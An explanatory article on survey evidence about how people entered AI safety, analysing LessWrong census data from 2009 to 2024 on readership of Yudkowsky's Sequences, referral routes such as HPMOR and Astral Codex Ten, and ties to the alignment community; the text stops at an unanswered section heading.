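# How people entered AI safety and what they had read: the survey evidence, 2009 to 2025

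## What were the rationality essays, and which surveys asked about them?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. The field was tiny in the 2000s and has since become a profession. In September 2025 the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, listed more than 300 AI safety roles, according to its *Survey results* (2025). One common account of how people entered the field starts with the Sequences, a long series of blog essays on rationality. Since 2009 several groups have run surveys that bear on this account, though they questioned different populations and few set out to test it.

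### The Sequences and LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, wrote the Sequences between 2006 and 2009. He grouped about half of his posts from those years into series by theme, which gave the collection its name. The Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, an index of those series, lists well over 300 titles. Most of the essays are about thinking. "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" argues that a belief should affect what its holder expects to see, and "The Bottom Line" argues that reasoning from a predetermined conclusion adds no support for it. Other series cover evolution, the use of words, quantum mechanics and the nature of morality.

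Yudkowsky's interest in AI came before the essays. Around 2001 he set up SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists (people who hope to enhance human beings through technology), and LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes his frustration with how the list's members reasoned. He tried to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, but failed and went to work on AI safety himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the rationality skills he thought the research required, hoping also to find and train new researchers. This is the community's own retrospective and may be tidier than the events were. If it is roughly right, the Sequences were partly a recruitment effort for AI safety from the start.

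Yudkowsky published most of the essays on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006. In 2009, after the blog's topics had drifted, he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and seeded it with his existing posts, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. The EA Forum dates the start of LessWrong to early March, while the *Timeline of the rationality community* puts it in February and the opening of posting to ordinary users on 5 March.

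Activity on LessWrong peaked in 2011–13. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting, some because they had moved to their own blogs, and activity reached a low in 2016–17. A team under Oliver Habryka then rebuilt the site and relaunched it in late 2017. Surveys of LessWrong users in 2012 and 2022 would therefore probably reach different sorts of people, with different reasons for using the site.

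The text also changed in 2015, when an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, collected the essays, leaving out some of the originals and adding others from the same years that had never belonged to a series. Two people who say they have read the Sequences may therefore have read somewhat different sets of essays.

### Where the essays turn to AI

The Sequences argue that advanced AI is dangerous, but the argument is spread across separate essays, including some on evolution. "An Alien God" describes natural selection as a powerful process for designing organisms that takes no account of anything a human would call good. "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" adds that the organisms do not themselves pursue what selection favoured. People, for example, crave sugar well past the point where it helps them survive or have children. This shows that a process that optimises hard for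 one thing can produce a mind that wants something else.

Yudkowsky's essays on morality argue against the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out for itself what is right. "No Universally Compelling Arguments" contends that no argument would move every possible mind, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and still indifferent to human ethics. "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" makes this point with a fable about a species that cares only about the sizes of its pebble heaps. Some of its members are sure that any intelligent machine would come to care about heap sizes too. "That Alien Message", which Yudkowsky filed with his essays on science, imagines humanity as the fast-thinking creation of much slower beings, whom it outwits. "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" recounts how he realized that the kind of AI he had once wanted to build could have destroyed the world.

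The overall argument is that an AI will pursue whatever goals result from how it was built, that intelligence alone will not bring those goals into line with what people value, and that its makers could not count on stopping it if it were much more capable than they are.

None of the six essays just described is in the four series that the Alignment Forum's index classes as "core", which cover evidence, explanation, self-deception and reductionism. Someone who started with the core and stopped after a quarter of the Sequences could have learned a lot about bias and little about AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Overcoming Bias*, warned that the posts depended heavily on each other and suggested reading them in chronological order, but a reader who did so would still have had to read about a year of posts before reaching "An Alien God". So a respondent who reported reading "about 25% of the Sequences"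 may not have encountered the argument about AI in them.

### Other ways in

Several other routes to these ideas appear as answers in the surveys. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, is a serial fan fiction by Yudkowsky, finished in 2015, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and many of its members came to work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours grew out of that movement and recommends this work to its readers.

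Structured teaching arrived later, and by 2021 a person could prepare for a career in AI safety without reading LessWrong. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts newcomers into teams to work on research projects. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began in 2021, takes participants through a set reading list in discussion groups. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across a wide range of tasks.)

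### Readership, first contact and attributed influence

The surveys measure three different things, and much confusion about the Sequences comes from treating one as if it were another.

*Readership* is how much of a text a respondent says she has read, regardless of when she read it. The LessWrong census, a volunteer-run survey of the site's users, measures it on a scale that doesn't record when the reading took place. *2022 Survey Results* (2023), written by a user called Screwtape, gives answers ranging from never having known that the Sequences existed, through about 25%, 50% and 75%, to "all or nearly all".

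*First contact* is the source from which a respondent says she first heard of a community or idea. That source can differ depending on which community or idea the survey asks about. The same census asked how people came to LessWrong, and the answer options included a friend, a link on another blog, a search engine and HPMOR. A person who found LessWrong through a search engine may have heard about AI risk years earlier, or not until much later.

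*Attributed influence* is what a respondent says was important in getting her involved. Surveys usually let her name several influences, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Maya is an invented survey respondent. In 2019 a friend tells her that some researchers worry about AI causing a catastrophe. In 2021 she takes a course on AI safety, which persuades her to apply for a job in the field, and she gets it. In 2023 she reads all of the Sequences because her new colleagues keep referring to them.

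If a survey had asked Maya in 2024 how much of the essays she had read, her answer would have put her in the top category, with people who read every post on Overcoming Bias as it appeared. Asked how she first came across AI risk, she would have named her friend. If the question was what got her involved, she would have named the course and perhaps mentioned the friend. All three answers would be true, but a survey that asked only about readership would make it look as if the essays had got her involved, when she read none of them until two years after she took the course.

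The measures can also understate the essays' influence. If Maya's friend had learned about AI risk from the Sequences, the essays would have influenced Maya indirectly, but none of her answers would show it.

### The surveys

Most of the evidence comes from four families of surveys. The table shows which of the three measures each family provides. For first contact and readership, it also shows what the surveys asked about, because hardly any asked about AI safety itself.

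| Family | Years | Organiser | Population | Measures offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong censuses | 2009, 2011–2014, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022–2025 | Volunteers, a different one in different periods | Self-selected users and readers of LessWrong; 61 to 3,083 respondents in the editions up to 2023 | Readership of the Sequences and first contact with LessWrong, though not in every edition |
| EA Surveys | From 2014, not every year | Rethink Priorities in recent editions | Self-identified effective altruists | First contact with effective altruism; attributed influence on involvement in it |
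| Open Philanthropy's survey | September–November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | 217 invited people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future | First contact with effective altruism and neighbouring ideas; attributed influence |
| Surveys of alignment resources and of course applicants | Early 2020s | Various small organisations and individuals | People working in AI safety, or interested in it | Use of particular learning resources; first contact with AI safety in one case; otherwise career needs and plans |

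The LessWrong censuses have run the longest, and the population they survey has varied the most. The blogger Scott Alexander ran the first in spring 2009, within a few months of the site's opening, and four more from 2011 to 2014, according to *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of posts announcing and reporting the censuses. Other volunteers took over in 2016, when the organisers also addressed the survey to the LessWrong "diaspora", people who had moved to other blogs. Screwtape has run it since the 2022 edition. Turnout was 3,083 in 2016, 61 in a short demographic survey in 2020, and 558 in 2023, as *2023 Survey Results* (2024) records. The 2025 census opened that December, and the index listed no results for it as of June 2026.

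It is also uncertain who counts as a user. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander had 1,090 respondents but could confirm only 519 as posters, because the rest reported no karma (the points users earn when others vote for their posts) or skipped the question. Screwtape conceded that he could not prove that only LessWrong users had filled in his form. This breadth is useful for studying readership, because it includes people who read without posting. However, the census describes an audience, most of which does not work on AI safety.

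The EA Surveys come closer to asking how people got involved, but they ask about effective altruism as a whole. A respondent who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong may care mainly about global poverty or farm animals, so that answer alone doesn't show an interest in AI.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, surveyed a much narrower group. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers, and about ten times as many people took the 2020 EA Survey. Most respondents were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy asked them in several different ways what had been important in their journey towards that work, and built a separate measure from each. Of the four survey families,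 this one covers attributed influence most fully, but its main findings list "Eliezer Yudkowsky's works" as one item and LessWrong as another, so they do not show the Sequences' influence separately.

The remaining surveys reached the people closest to AI safety but asked the least about the essays. *Quick survey on AI alignment resources*, a call for responses from June 2022, invited anyone interested in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or already working on it. Respondents selected the books, courses, podcasts and newsletters they had spent more than half an hour on and rated how useful each was. The list included some later series of posts on alignment but not Yudkowsky's original Sequences. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two more surveys, one that AI Safety Support ran in early 2021 and one about the AGI Safety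 Fundamentals course, with 61 respondents. The questions it reports cover what information people lacked, what would help them and what they planned to do after the course, but none cover what they had already read.

### Did any survey ask about the order?

No survey found so far asked people directly whether they had read the Sequences before they entered AI safety. The closest is a questionnaire from Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, aimed at the effective altruism and rationality communities. The post announcing it, *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, says that the organisers wanted to see how people's first exposure to AI safety related to the arguments they now found convincing, and that they expected about 100 responses. After criticism from readers, they added a question on which of a set of learning tasks people had completed. No published results have been found,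 and they would not have shown whether people read the Sequences before entering the field, because a list of completed tasks does not show when people completed them. One reader who gave up on the form objected that he did not know when he first heard of AI safety, having picked it up gradually.

Interviews can establish the order of events where questionnaires do not. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, traced the paths of eleven researchers into the field. It warned that they were not a random sample, and even if they were, eleven people would be too few to estimate a share for the whole field.

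The order therefore has to be inferred, and the two measures put limits on how many people read the essays before entering the field. Attributed influence gives a minimum, because anyone who truthfully credits the Sequences with bringing her in must have read at least some of them beforehand. Readership gives a maximum, because it includes everyone like Maya who came to the essays afterwards. The true figure would be fairly easy to narrow down if one survey had asked the same people working in AI safety both questions. But the readership figures come from LessWrong's audience and the best figures on influence come from Open Philanthropy's invited list, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

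The 2022 census included a question about how long respondents had been in the community, which makes it possible to compare longtime members with newcomers, but no question about when they began working on AI safety. Its list of professions included "Computers (AI)", which would cover both safety researchers and engineers building recommendation systems.

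## How much of the Sequences had LessWrong users read?

Yudkowsky spread his argument about AI over essays outside the four core series, so only someone who has read nearly all of the Sequences is sure to have seen all of it. In the 2011 LessWrong census, 253 people said they had read almost all of the Sequences, 23% of those who answered the question. In 2024 the share was 41%, but far fewer people took the census, so that was only 111 people.

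Turnout has swung widely from one census to the next:

| Census | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 | about 300 | 61 | 186 | 558 | 279 |

Turnout depended partly on how much the organisers publicised the census. In 2023 Screwtape got two rationalist podcasts to announce it and LessWrong to put a banner on its front page. In 2024 he had a busy December and publicised it less, and turnout halved. A fall in the number of complete readers between two censuses therefore doesn't show that fewer people were reading the essays. The series ends with 2024, the latest census with results in LessWrong's index.

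### What the organisers asked

The 2009 survey can't serve as the start of the series because Alexander asked what percentage of the posts on Overcoming Bias people had read. He noted that Yudkowsky had written about 700 and Robin Hanson probably about as many. Someone who had read everything by Yudkowsky and nothing by Hanson would have had to answer "about 50%". Alexander asked such people to explain themselves, but the percentage alone doesn't distinguish them from people who had read half of each author's posts.

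From 2011 he asked people how much of the Sequences they had read, described the Sequences as the collection of Yudkowsky's original posts, and linked to a list. *LessWrong and cryonics*, a statistical analysis of the census data from 2009 to 2014, reproduces both this wording and the earlier one. The newer wording leaves some doubt about what counts as all of the Sequences. Some respondents might have counted all 700 or so posts, and others only the posts that belong to a series.

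The answer options changed too. In 2011 the two lowest options were for people who had never looked at the Sequences and people who had given them a quick glance. In 2012 Alexander split the first option by whether people had heard of the Sequences, and replaced the second with "less than 25%". By 2022 the survey also had an option for people who had read the "highlights", a shorter selection of the essays.

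### What respondents answered

The table compares the first two censuses that included the question with the latest three. The percentages are shares of the people who answered the question, so those for 2011 and 2012 differ slightly from the published figures, which include people who left it blank.

| Amount read | 2011 | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had never heard of them | not offered | 99 (8.5%) | 3 (1.6%) | 16 (2.9%) | 8 (3.0%) |
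| Never looked at them | 89 (8.2%) | 23 (2.0%) | 16 (8.7%) | 35 (6.3%) | 18 (6.7%) |
| A quick glance (2011) or less than 25% | 234 (21.6%) | 227 (19.5%) | 24 (13.0%) | 94 (17.0%) | 43 (15.9%) |
| The highlights | not offered | not offered | 6 (3.3%) | 27 (4.9%) | 13 (4.8%) |
| About 25% | 170 (15.7%) | 145 (12.4%) | 8 (4.3%) | 52 (9.4%) | 14 (5.2%) |
| About 50% | 169 (15.6%) | 164 (14.1%) | 24 (13.0%) | 59 (10.7%) | 25 (9.3%) |
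| About 75% | 167 (15.4%) | 203 (17.4%) | 30 (16.3%) | 58 (10.5%) | 38 (14.1%) |
| All or nearly all | 253 (23.4%) | 306 (26.2%) | 73 (39.7%) | 211 (38.2%) | 111 (41.1%) |
| People who answered | 1,082 | 1,167 | 184 | 552 | 270 |

Two of the published percentages are wrong. *2011 Survey Results* gives the quick-glance group as 234 people, or 32.5%, and at least one later comment on the site repeats that figure, but 234 is 21.5% of 1,090. The shares add up to about 110% with the published figure and just over 99% with the corrected one, which is consistent with eight people having skipped the question. The 2012 results give the 306 people who had read nearly everything as 24.9%, but 306 is 25.9% of the 1,183 people in that tally.

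The organisers also asked the question in 2013, 2014 and 2016. Screwtape later charted the answers and noticed a jump of about ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022. He seems to have meant the top category, complete readers, which would put their share near 30% in 2016. Most of the rise would then have happened between 2016 and 2022, when the only censuses were the two small ones of 2017 and 2020.

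The share has hardly changed since 2022. If these were random samples, the margin of error would be about seven points for 2022 and about six for 2024, so the differences between the last three censuses could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 2011 and 2024 is far too large for that.

### Fewer people had read only part

In the lower rows of the table, the share of respondents who had read little or none of the Sequences stays about the same, so these rows don't suggest that LessWrong users as a whole now read more of the essays. In 2011, 30% of those who answered had at most glanced at the Sequences. In 2024, 30% had read less than a quarter or only the highlights. In the other three censuses, the share was between 27% and 31%.

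The share of answers from people who had read about a quarter, half or three quarters of the Sequences fell from 47% in 2011 to 29% in 2024. The share from people who had read all of them rose by almost exactly as much. Among people who had read at least a quarter, one in three had finished in 2011, compared with 59% in 2024.

In 2012, most respondents who had read none of the Sequences had never heard of them, but in recent surveys most non-readers had. The 2012 survey found 99 people who had never heard of the Sequences and 23 who knew of them but had never looked at them. Alexander recommended the essays to the 99 in his write-up. In 2024, 8 had never heard of them and 18 had heard of them but not read them. The 2024 numbers are small, but the same reversal appears in 2022 and 2023.

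As early as the 2012 census, 659 respondents had read every chapter of Yudkowsky's HPMOR published by then, more than twice as many as had read nearly all of his Sequences.

### Why did the share of complete readers rise?

Screwtape guessed that the jump after 2016 happened because fewer people had found the survey, and those who did were unusually devoted to LessWrong. Some of the evidence fits this guess. *2022 Survey Results* records that 172 of the 186 responses came in the first week, which suggests that respondents visited the site often. Only 28% of that year's respondents had never posted or commented, compared with 47% in 2012. In 2024, more than half had taken an earlier census.

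However, the 2023 census does not fit this explanation well. Turnout tripled from the year before, and 42% of respondents had never posted or commented, close to the 2012 figure. If the high share of complete readers in 2022 had come mainly from a small and devoted sample, it should have dropped noticeably in 2023, but it only went from 39.7% to 38.2%. When turnout halved in 2024, the number of complete readers roughly halved too. Later respondents also did not spend more time on the site. The median was 10 minutes a day in 2012, 2023 and 2024. If the sample had simply lost its casual members, it should also have contained fewer people who had read little or nothing, but it did not.

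That last point is weaker than it looks, because two changes could have cancelled out. The later censuses might have reached a more devoted set of old members, and also new visitors who came for something else and never opened the essays. The published totals can't rule this out.

Longer membership fits the rise in complete readers better. Reading accumulates, and many respondents in 2012 had not had much time to read. Their median time on LessWrong was two years, and three quarters had been there for 40 months or less. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, the median time in the community was five years, and a quarter of respondents had been there for ten years or more. Turnout and the mix of respondents changed over those three years, but the median did not, and the share of complete readers varied by only a few points. Longer membership would also produce the pattern in the table, in which people who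 were partway through in the early years had mostly finished by the later ones. People who disliked the essays may also have left, which would raise the share among those who stayed even if nobody read any more.

The share of respondents who had finished the Sequences rose from 26% in 2012 to 38% in 2023, while the share who had been around for more than two years rose from about half to about three quarters. If the chance of having finished depended only on whether a person had been around that long, the second change could fully explain the first only if roughly 2% of the newer people had finished, against 50% of the rest. The 2% is hard to believe of people keen enough to fill in a long survey about the site. So either many people keep reading well after their second year, which is plausible with several hundred essays, or something besides time contributed to the rise.

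The 2015 ebook is the obvious candidate explanation, since it turned a web of linked posts into a single book with a clear end. It may also have changed what people meant by "all". Someone who finished the ebook would probably choose the top answer, but might have hesitated under the 2011 wording, which referred to Yudkowsky's original posts. The timing supports this explanation only modestly, because the ebook had been out for about a year by the 2016 census and the large jump came later. Its effect would have had to build up slowly.

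The highlights are a poor explanation for the rise, because the survey had a separate answer for people who had read only those, and at most 5% chose it in any year. In 2012 these people would presumably have answered "less than 25%". Adding them to that group for 2024 gives 21%, compared with 19% in 2012. Reading the highlights might have led some people to read the rest of the Sequences, but it might equally have led them to read no further.

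Longer membership probably explains more of the rise than a change in who took the survey does, at least from 2022 onwards. The ebook may also have contributed. Each of these could have contributed to the rise even if the essays didn't reach a larger public.

### Had newer members read less?

A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* went through the individual answers and found that how much of the Sequences users had read, how long they had been in the community and how much karma they had were all positively correlated. The commenter did not report how strong the correlations were.

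The relationship between reading and time in the community is harder to establish for later years, because the published results for 2022 to 2024 report the two as separate totals. The individual answers are public, except for those of people who asked to keep theirs private, and the files from 2022 onwards would be the best ones for comparing the two. The older files are harder to use. *LessWrong and cryonics* drops the question about time in the community because people had typed their answers in so many formats that using them would have taken a massive amount of editing, and it warns anyone running a survey against free-response questions. The later answers also needed cleaning. For example, one respondent in 2023 claimed 2,019 years of membership, and another in 2024 claimed an hour and a half.

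The same analysis combines 3,920 public responses from five censuses, and its summary shows an average of about 42% for the Sequences question. This isn't a reliable estimate of how much respondents had read, because the code only counts answers that contain digits. It converts "about 50%" to 50 but treats an answer such as "nearly all" as blank. The average therefore excludes respondents from 2011 to 2014 who had read all of the Sequences, as well as people who had read none. The analysis is about attitudes to cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and doesn't present the figure as an estimate of readership.

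In 2011, 302 survey respondents had been around since the Overcoming Bias days, when Yudkowsky was still writing the Sequences. Only 253 people in the whole sample had read almost all of the essays, so at least 49 of the 302 had not, even though they could have followed the series as it appeared. All 253 may have been among the 302, since the published totals don't rule it out.

By 2024 that was no longer possible. Of the 260 people who said how they had found LessWrong, only 20 had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. Even if all 20 had read everything, and the 19 respondents who skipped the question were also veterans who had read everything, at least 72 of the 111 complete readers arrived after LessWrong opened, when most of the essays had already been published. The high share in 2024 therefore came mostly from later arrivals who had gone back and read several hundred old posts.

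This still doesn't give a rate for recent newcomers. Only 26 respondents in 2024 had been in the community for a year or less, so even a full cross-tabulation would give a very uncertain figure.

### Did people who had read more worry more about AI?

The commenter who analysed the 2011 answers also tested this, but averaged reading with karma and time in the community to measure attachment to LessWrong. Among 822 respondents, those who were more attached more often named unfriendly AI (advanced AI whose goals conflict with human welfare) as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They also expected the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world) to come sooner, and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a disaster that killed more than 90% of people. These links remained when the commenter left time in the community out of the measure.

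This is about as close as the census comes to linking the essays with concern about AI, and it doesn't show which led to the other. The essays may have persuaded people, or people who already worried about AI may have had more reason to keep reading.

The 2011 totals also show that most heavy readers of the Sequences did not name unfriendly AI as the disaster they feared most. Of all respondents, 180 chose unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than the 194 who chose an engineered pandemic, while 420 had read about three quarters of the Sequences or more. Even if all 180 were among those 420, at least 240 heavy readers chose something else or skipped the question. Some of them may still have taken the risk from AI seriously. The median respondent did not expect the Singularity until 2080, and someone could reasonably accept Yudkowsky's argument and think a pandemic was more likely to come first.

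When Screwtape asked people to name the most important lesson they had learned, the answers were also about thinking. In *2022 Survey Results*, the two most common, with eight mentions each, were "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" and "Conservation of Expected Evidence", which argues that if seeing something would make you more confident in a belief, not seeing it should make you less confident. No lesson named by two or more people was about AI. The question invited answers about thinking, so the responses don't show that readers had ignored the essays on AI, but they are consistent with an audience that had come to the Sequences for more than one reason.

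## How did people reach LessWrong, and how many went on to AI safety?

In *2011 Survey Results*, the largest group, 28% of respondents, had been around since the Overcoming Bias days. In 2024, the largest group, 57 people, had come from HPMOR, and the next largest, 45 people, had come from Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex or its successor, Astral Codex Ten.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
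|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 27.7% | 22.4% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| HPMOR | 18.0% | 22.1% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | no figure | no figure | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Another blog (2011 and 2012: any blog) | 23.8% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.4% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| A search engine | 8.8% | no figure | 16.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
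| An effective altruism site | no figure | no figure | no figure | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Number of people | 1,090 | 1,183 | 177 | 523 | 260 |

The percentages for 2011 and 2012 include people who skipped the question, while the later ones exclude them. Excluding them throughout would raise the 2012 figures by less than a percentage point and the 2011 figures by about three points at most. The table has a ten-year gap partly because no survey was run in some of those years. The 2017 results had also not been written up when *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* listed the censuses to date.

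### HPMOR and Alexander's blogs

HPMOR was the largest source of referrals in the last three censuses in the table but not in the first two, although Screwtape wrote in 2023 that it basically always had been. In 2011, people who had come from blogs and people who had been there since Overcoming Bias each outnumbered those who had come from HPMOR, and in 2012 the three groups were almost level.

Yudkowsky published HPMOR under the pen name "Less Wrong". Screwtape, who found LessWrong through the story, remembered its author's notes telling readers to visit the site, but when he checked, only one or two did. He suspected that HPMOR had reached people whom an economics professor's blog never would, and that most of the potential audience for a Harry Potter fan fiction had probably read it by then. Other fiction accounts for about 1% of referrals in the years when the survey included it as an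 option.

The 2023 answers fit that suspicion. When Screwtape repeated the count without anyone who had been in the community for more than five years, HPMOR's share fell to 21.5%. Subtracting his figures from the totals gives a share of 38% (84 of 221) among longer-standing members. So people were still arriving through HPMOR years after Yudkowsky finished it, but a much larger share of those who arrived before about 2018 had come that way. Effective altruism sites show the opposite pattern, with 20 of the 21 people who had come from one belonging to the newer group.

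Podcast promotion could have inflated HPMOR's share in the 2023 census, but the share was just as high in *2022 Survey Results*, before Screwtape had approached any podcasts. One of the podcasts that announced the 2023 census, The Bayesian Conspiracy, is co-hosted by Eneasz Brodski, who voiced Harry in an audio version of HPMOR, so its listeners may include unusually many fans of the story.

HPMOR's share then fell by almost seven points in 2024. If both censuses were random samples, a change that large would happen by chance about one time in 25, so it may be real. About 45% of respondents in both years had been in the community for more than five years, so a change in how long they had been around can't explain the fall. Screwtape remarked that the era of HPMOR might be ending and the era of Astral Codex Ten beginning. There is less evidence for the second part, since the share for Alexander's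 blogs rose by only one point.

Between 2011 and 2024, Alexander seems to have largely replaced many smaller blogs as a source of new LessWrong readers. Blogs of all kinds brought in 24% of respondents in 2011 and 28% in 2024. Of the 134 people who named a blog or site in 2011, 18 named Common Sense Atheism, 11 named Hacker News, and most of the others listed had sent only one or two people each. Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013, and by 2024 he accounted for 45 of the 72 blog referrals.

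His blog, Slate Star Codex, had also become more central than LessWrong to many people in the wider community. In the 2016 diaspora census, 1,137 people said they read the blog regularly, compared with 239 for LessWrong.

### The newest members

For 2024, Screwtape also counted referral sources among people who had been in the community for a year or less. Astral Codex Ten was the most common, with 9 of 42 answers (21.4%), followed by HPMOR with 8 (19.0%), other blogs with 7, and search engines and effective altruism sites with 3 each. Two people came through a friend.

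First and second place differ by one person. Even if the 42 were a random sample of newcomers, HPMOR's true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%, and Astral Codex Ten's from about 12% to 36%. The ranking is therefore almost uninformative, although it is reasonable to conclude that both routes were still in use.

The figure of 42 newcomers is also doubtful, because only 26 people in the whole census reported having been in the community for a year or less. Screwtape probably removed only the people who gave a longer time, which kept those who left the question blank. The same thing seems to have happened in 2023, when he reported referrals for 302 people with five years or less in the community, though only 290 had given a time in that range. The error hardly matters in a group of 302, but at least 16 of the 42, more than a third, may not have been newcomers.

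### The essays as a second step

Many readers therefore read something else before the Sequences. In 2024, 39% of those who answered had found LessWrong through HPMOR or one of Alexander's blogs, or 50% if other blogs are included. Those who came from HPMOR had already read many chapters involving Yudkowsky's ideas about reasoning before they read his essays, if they read them at all. When Alexander recommended the Sequences in his 2012 write-up, he introduced Yudkowsky as the man who had written HPMOR.

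This makes it harder to credit the essays with bringing people into AI safety. Suppose a student reads HPMOR, follows it to LessWrong, reads the essays on AI there and later takes a research job. If a survey asked about first contact, she would name the fan fiction. She might name either the story or the essays if it asked about influence, because she would never have found the essays without the story, but the story alone would not have changed her career.

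The essays may also have been the first step for more people than the table suggests, because "the Sequences" was not one of the listed answers. A Hacker News link, a search result or a friend's recommendation might have led straight to one of Yudkowsky's posts. In 2024 Screwtape asked people who had come from another blog or website to name it, and one wrote "The sequences epub". Anyone else who started with the essays could be in almost any row of the table, so only those who came from HPMOR clearly read something else first. Some who came from Alexander's blogs may have followed a link to a particular essay.

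### How many LessWrong users work on AI safety?

In 2024, Screwtape asked census respondents whether they considered themselves members of various neighbouring communities, including AI alignment. For AI alignment, 62 people (23.8%) said yes, 75 (28.8%) said "sorta" and 123 (47.3%) said no. This is the closest available figure to the share of users who work on AI safety, which the census doesn't measure.

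There are no equivalent figures for earlier years. The results for 2022 and 2023 list effective altruism and several much smaller groups, such as Glowfic (a form of collaborative fiction), but not alignment. In 2023 many people wrote in AI safety as a community they belonged to, which surprised Screwtape, who had thought of it as a field of work. Alignment was on the list in 2024.

The 23.8% probably includes many people with no job in AI safety, and it may leave out a few who have one, because the question was about belonging to a community rather than working in the field. A student who goes to alignment reading groups might well have said yes, while a policy researcher who works on AI risk but has little to do with the alignment scene might have said no. Respondents also seem to have been reluctant to give a plain yes, since only 45.5% did so when asked whether they were members of LessWrong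 itself.

The question about profession has a longer history:

| Worked or studied in AI | 2011 | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 43 | 39 | 32 | 82 | 41 |
| Share | 3.9% | 3.3% | 18.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The share of respondents working in AI was about four times as high in 2024 as in 2011, but their number was almost the same because turnout had fallen by three quarters. Perhaps people working in AI kept taking the census while others stopped. The AI industry also grew a lot between 2012 and 2022, and a community full of programmers would have sent more people into it even if nobody had read about AI risk. Screwtape noted that the AI category had blurred, since a lot of AI work is now practical computing, which has its own entry on the list.

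Working in AI is a poor measure of working on AI safety. In 2024, 41 respondents worked in AI and 62 belonged to the alignment community, so at least 21 of the community's members gave another field or skipped the question. Some of them could have been doing safety work as mathematicians, philosophers or lawyers. The share of respondents who worked on AI safety in 2024 was probably well below 24%, but the published totals can't be used to calculate a minimum.

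The same census provides one sign that LessWrong affects people's careers. In it, 34 people (12.7%) said they had got a job or found an employee through the community, and another 17 said maybe. Screwtape did not ask which field the jobs were in, and the question counted employers together with the people they hired.

### People who left, and people who arrived from the field

"Went on" in this section's question implies that people found LessWrong before AI safety. The census can't confirm that order and could mislead in either direction.

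The LessWrong census could miss people who entered AI safety after taking it. In 2011, 470 respondents, 43% of the total, were students. If some of them began working on AI risk five years later, the 2011 census would still have recorded them as students, and because it was anonymous, nobody can follow them up. They would appear in a later census only if they took it, and many active users never did. About 600 respondents to Alexander's 2012 census had posted or commented on the site, while another user counted 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments there. Alexander also knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had not taken the survey.

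On the other hand, some people in the recent censuses probably worked on AI safety before they used LessWrong. The site now carries so much alignment research that the 2023 census included a question on whether this had been good for the world. Respondents gave it an average of 6.7 out of 10, and AI content was a common answer to both what was best and what was worst about the site. Screwtape skips most of the AI posts and assumes that someone else reads only those. A researcher who uses the site to keep up with her field would have counted towards the 23.8%, even if LessWrong had played no part in her choice of career.

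### How worried were respondents about AI?

In the early years, many more people worried about AI than worked on it. In 2011, 180 people picked unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, four times the number who worked in AI.

AI slipped from second place that year to third in 2012, when the question was which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100:

| Disaster judged most likely | 2011 | 2012 |
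|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 (17.8%) | 272 (23%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.5%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (13.3%) | 171 (14.5%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (13.9%) | 155 (13.1%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12.3%) | 137 (11.6%) |
| Natural pandemic | 89 (8.2%) | 99 (8.4%) |

Pandemics of both kinds together got more than twice as many votes as AI in 2012. This surprised one reader, who wondered whether the site was discussing the wrong risks. Of the 961 respondents who said how much they had given that year to the Singularity Institute (Yudkowsky's AI research organisation) or to CFAR (which runs rationality workshops), at least three quarters had given nothing. Many of them were students with little to give, so this is only weak evidence of indifference to AI risk.

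The results for 2022 to 2024 contain no such ranking, so we can't tell from them whether AI has since moved to the top. Respondents' median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2040 in the 2024 survey, four decades earlier than in 2011. Their median estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 90% of people by 2100 rose from 20% in 2011 to 30% in 2024. Some of that increase may be due to AI, but the question didn't cover causes.

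### Were people who had read the Sequences more likely to join the alignment community?

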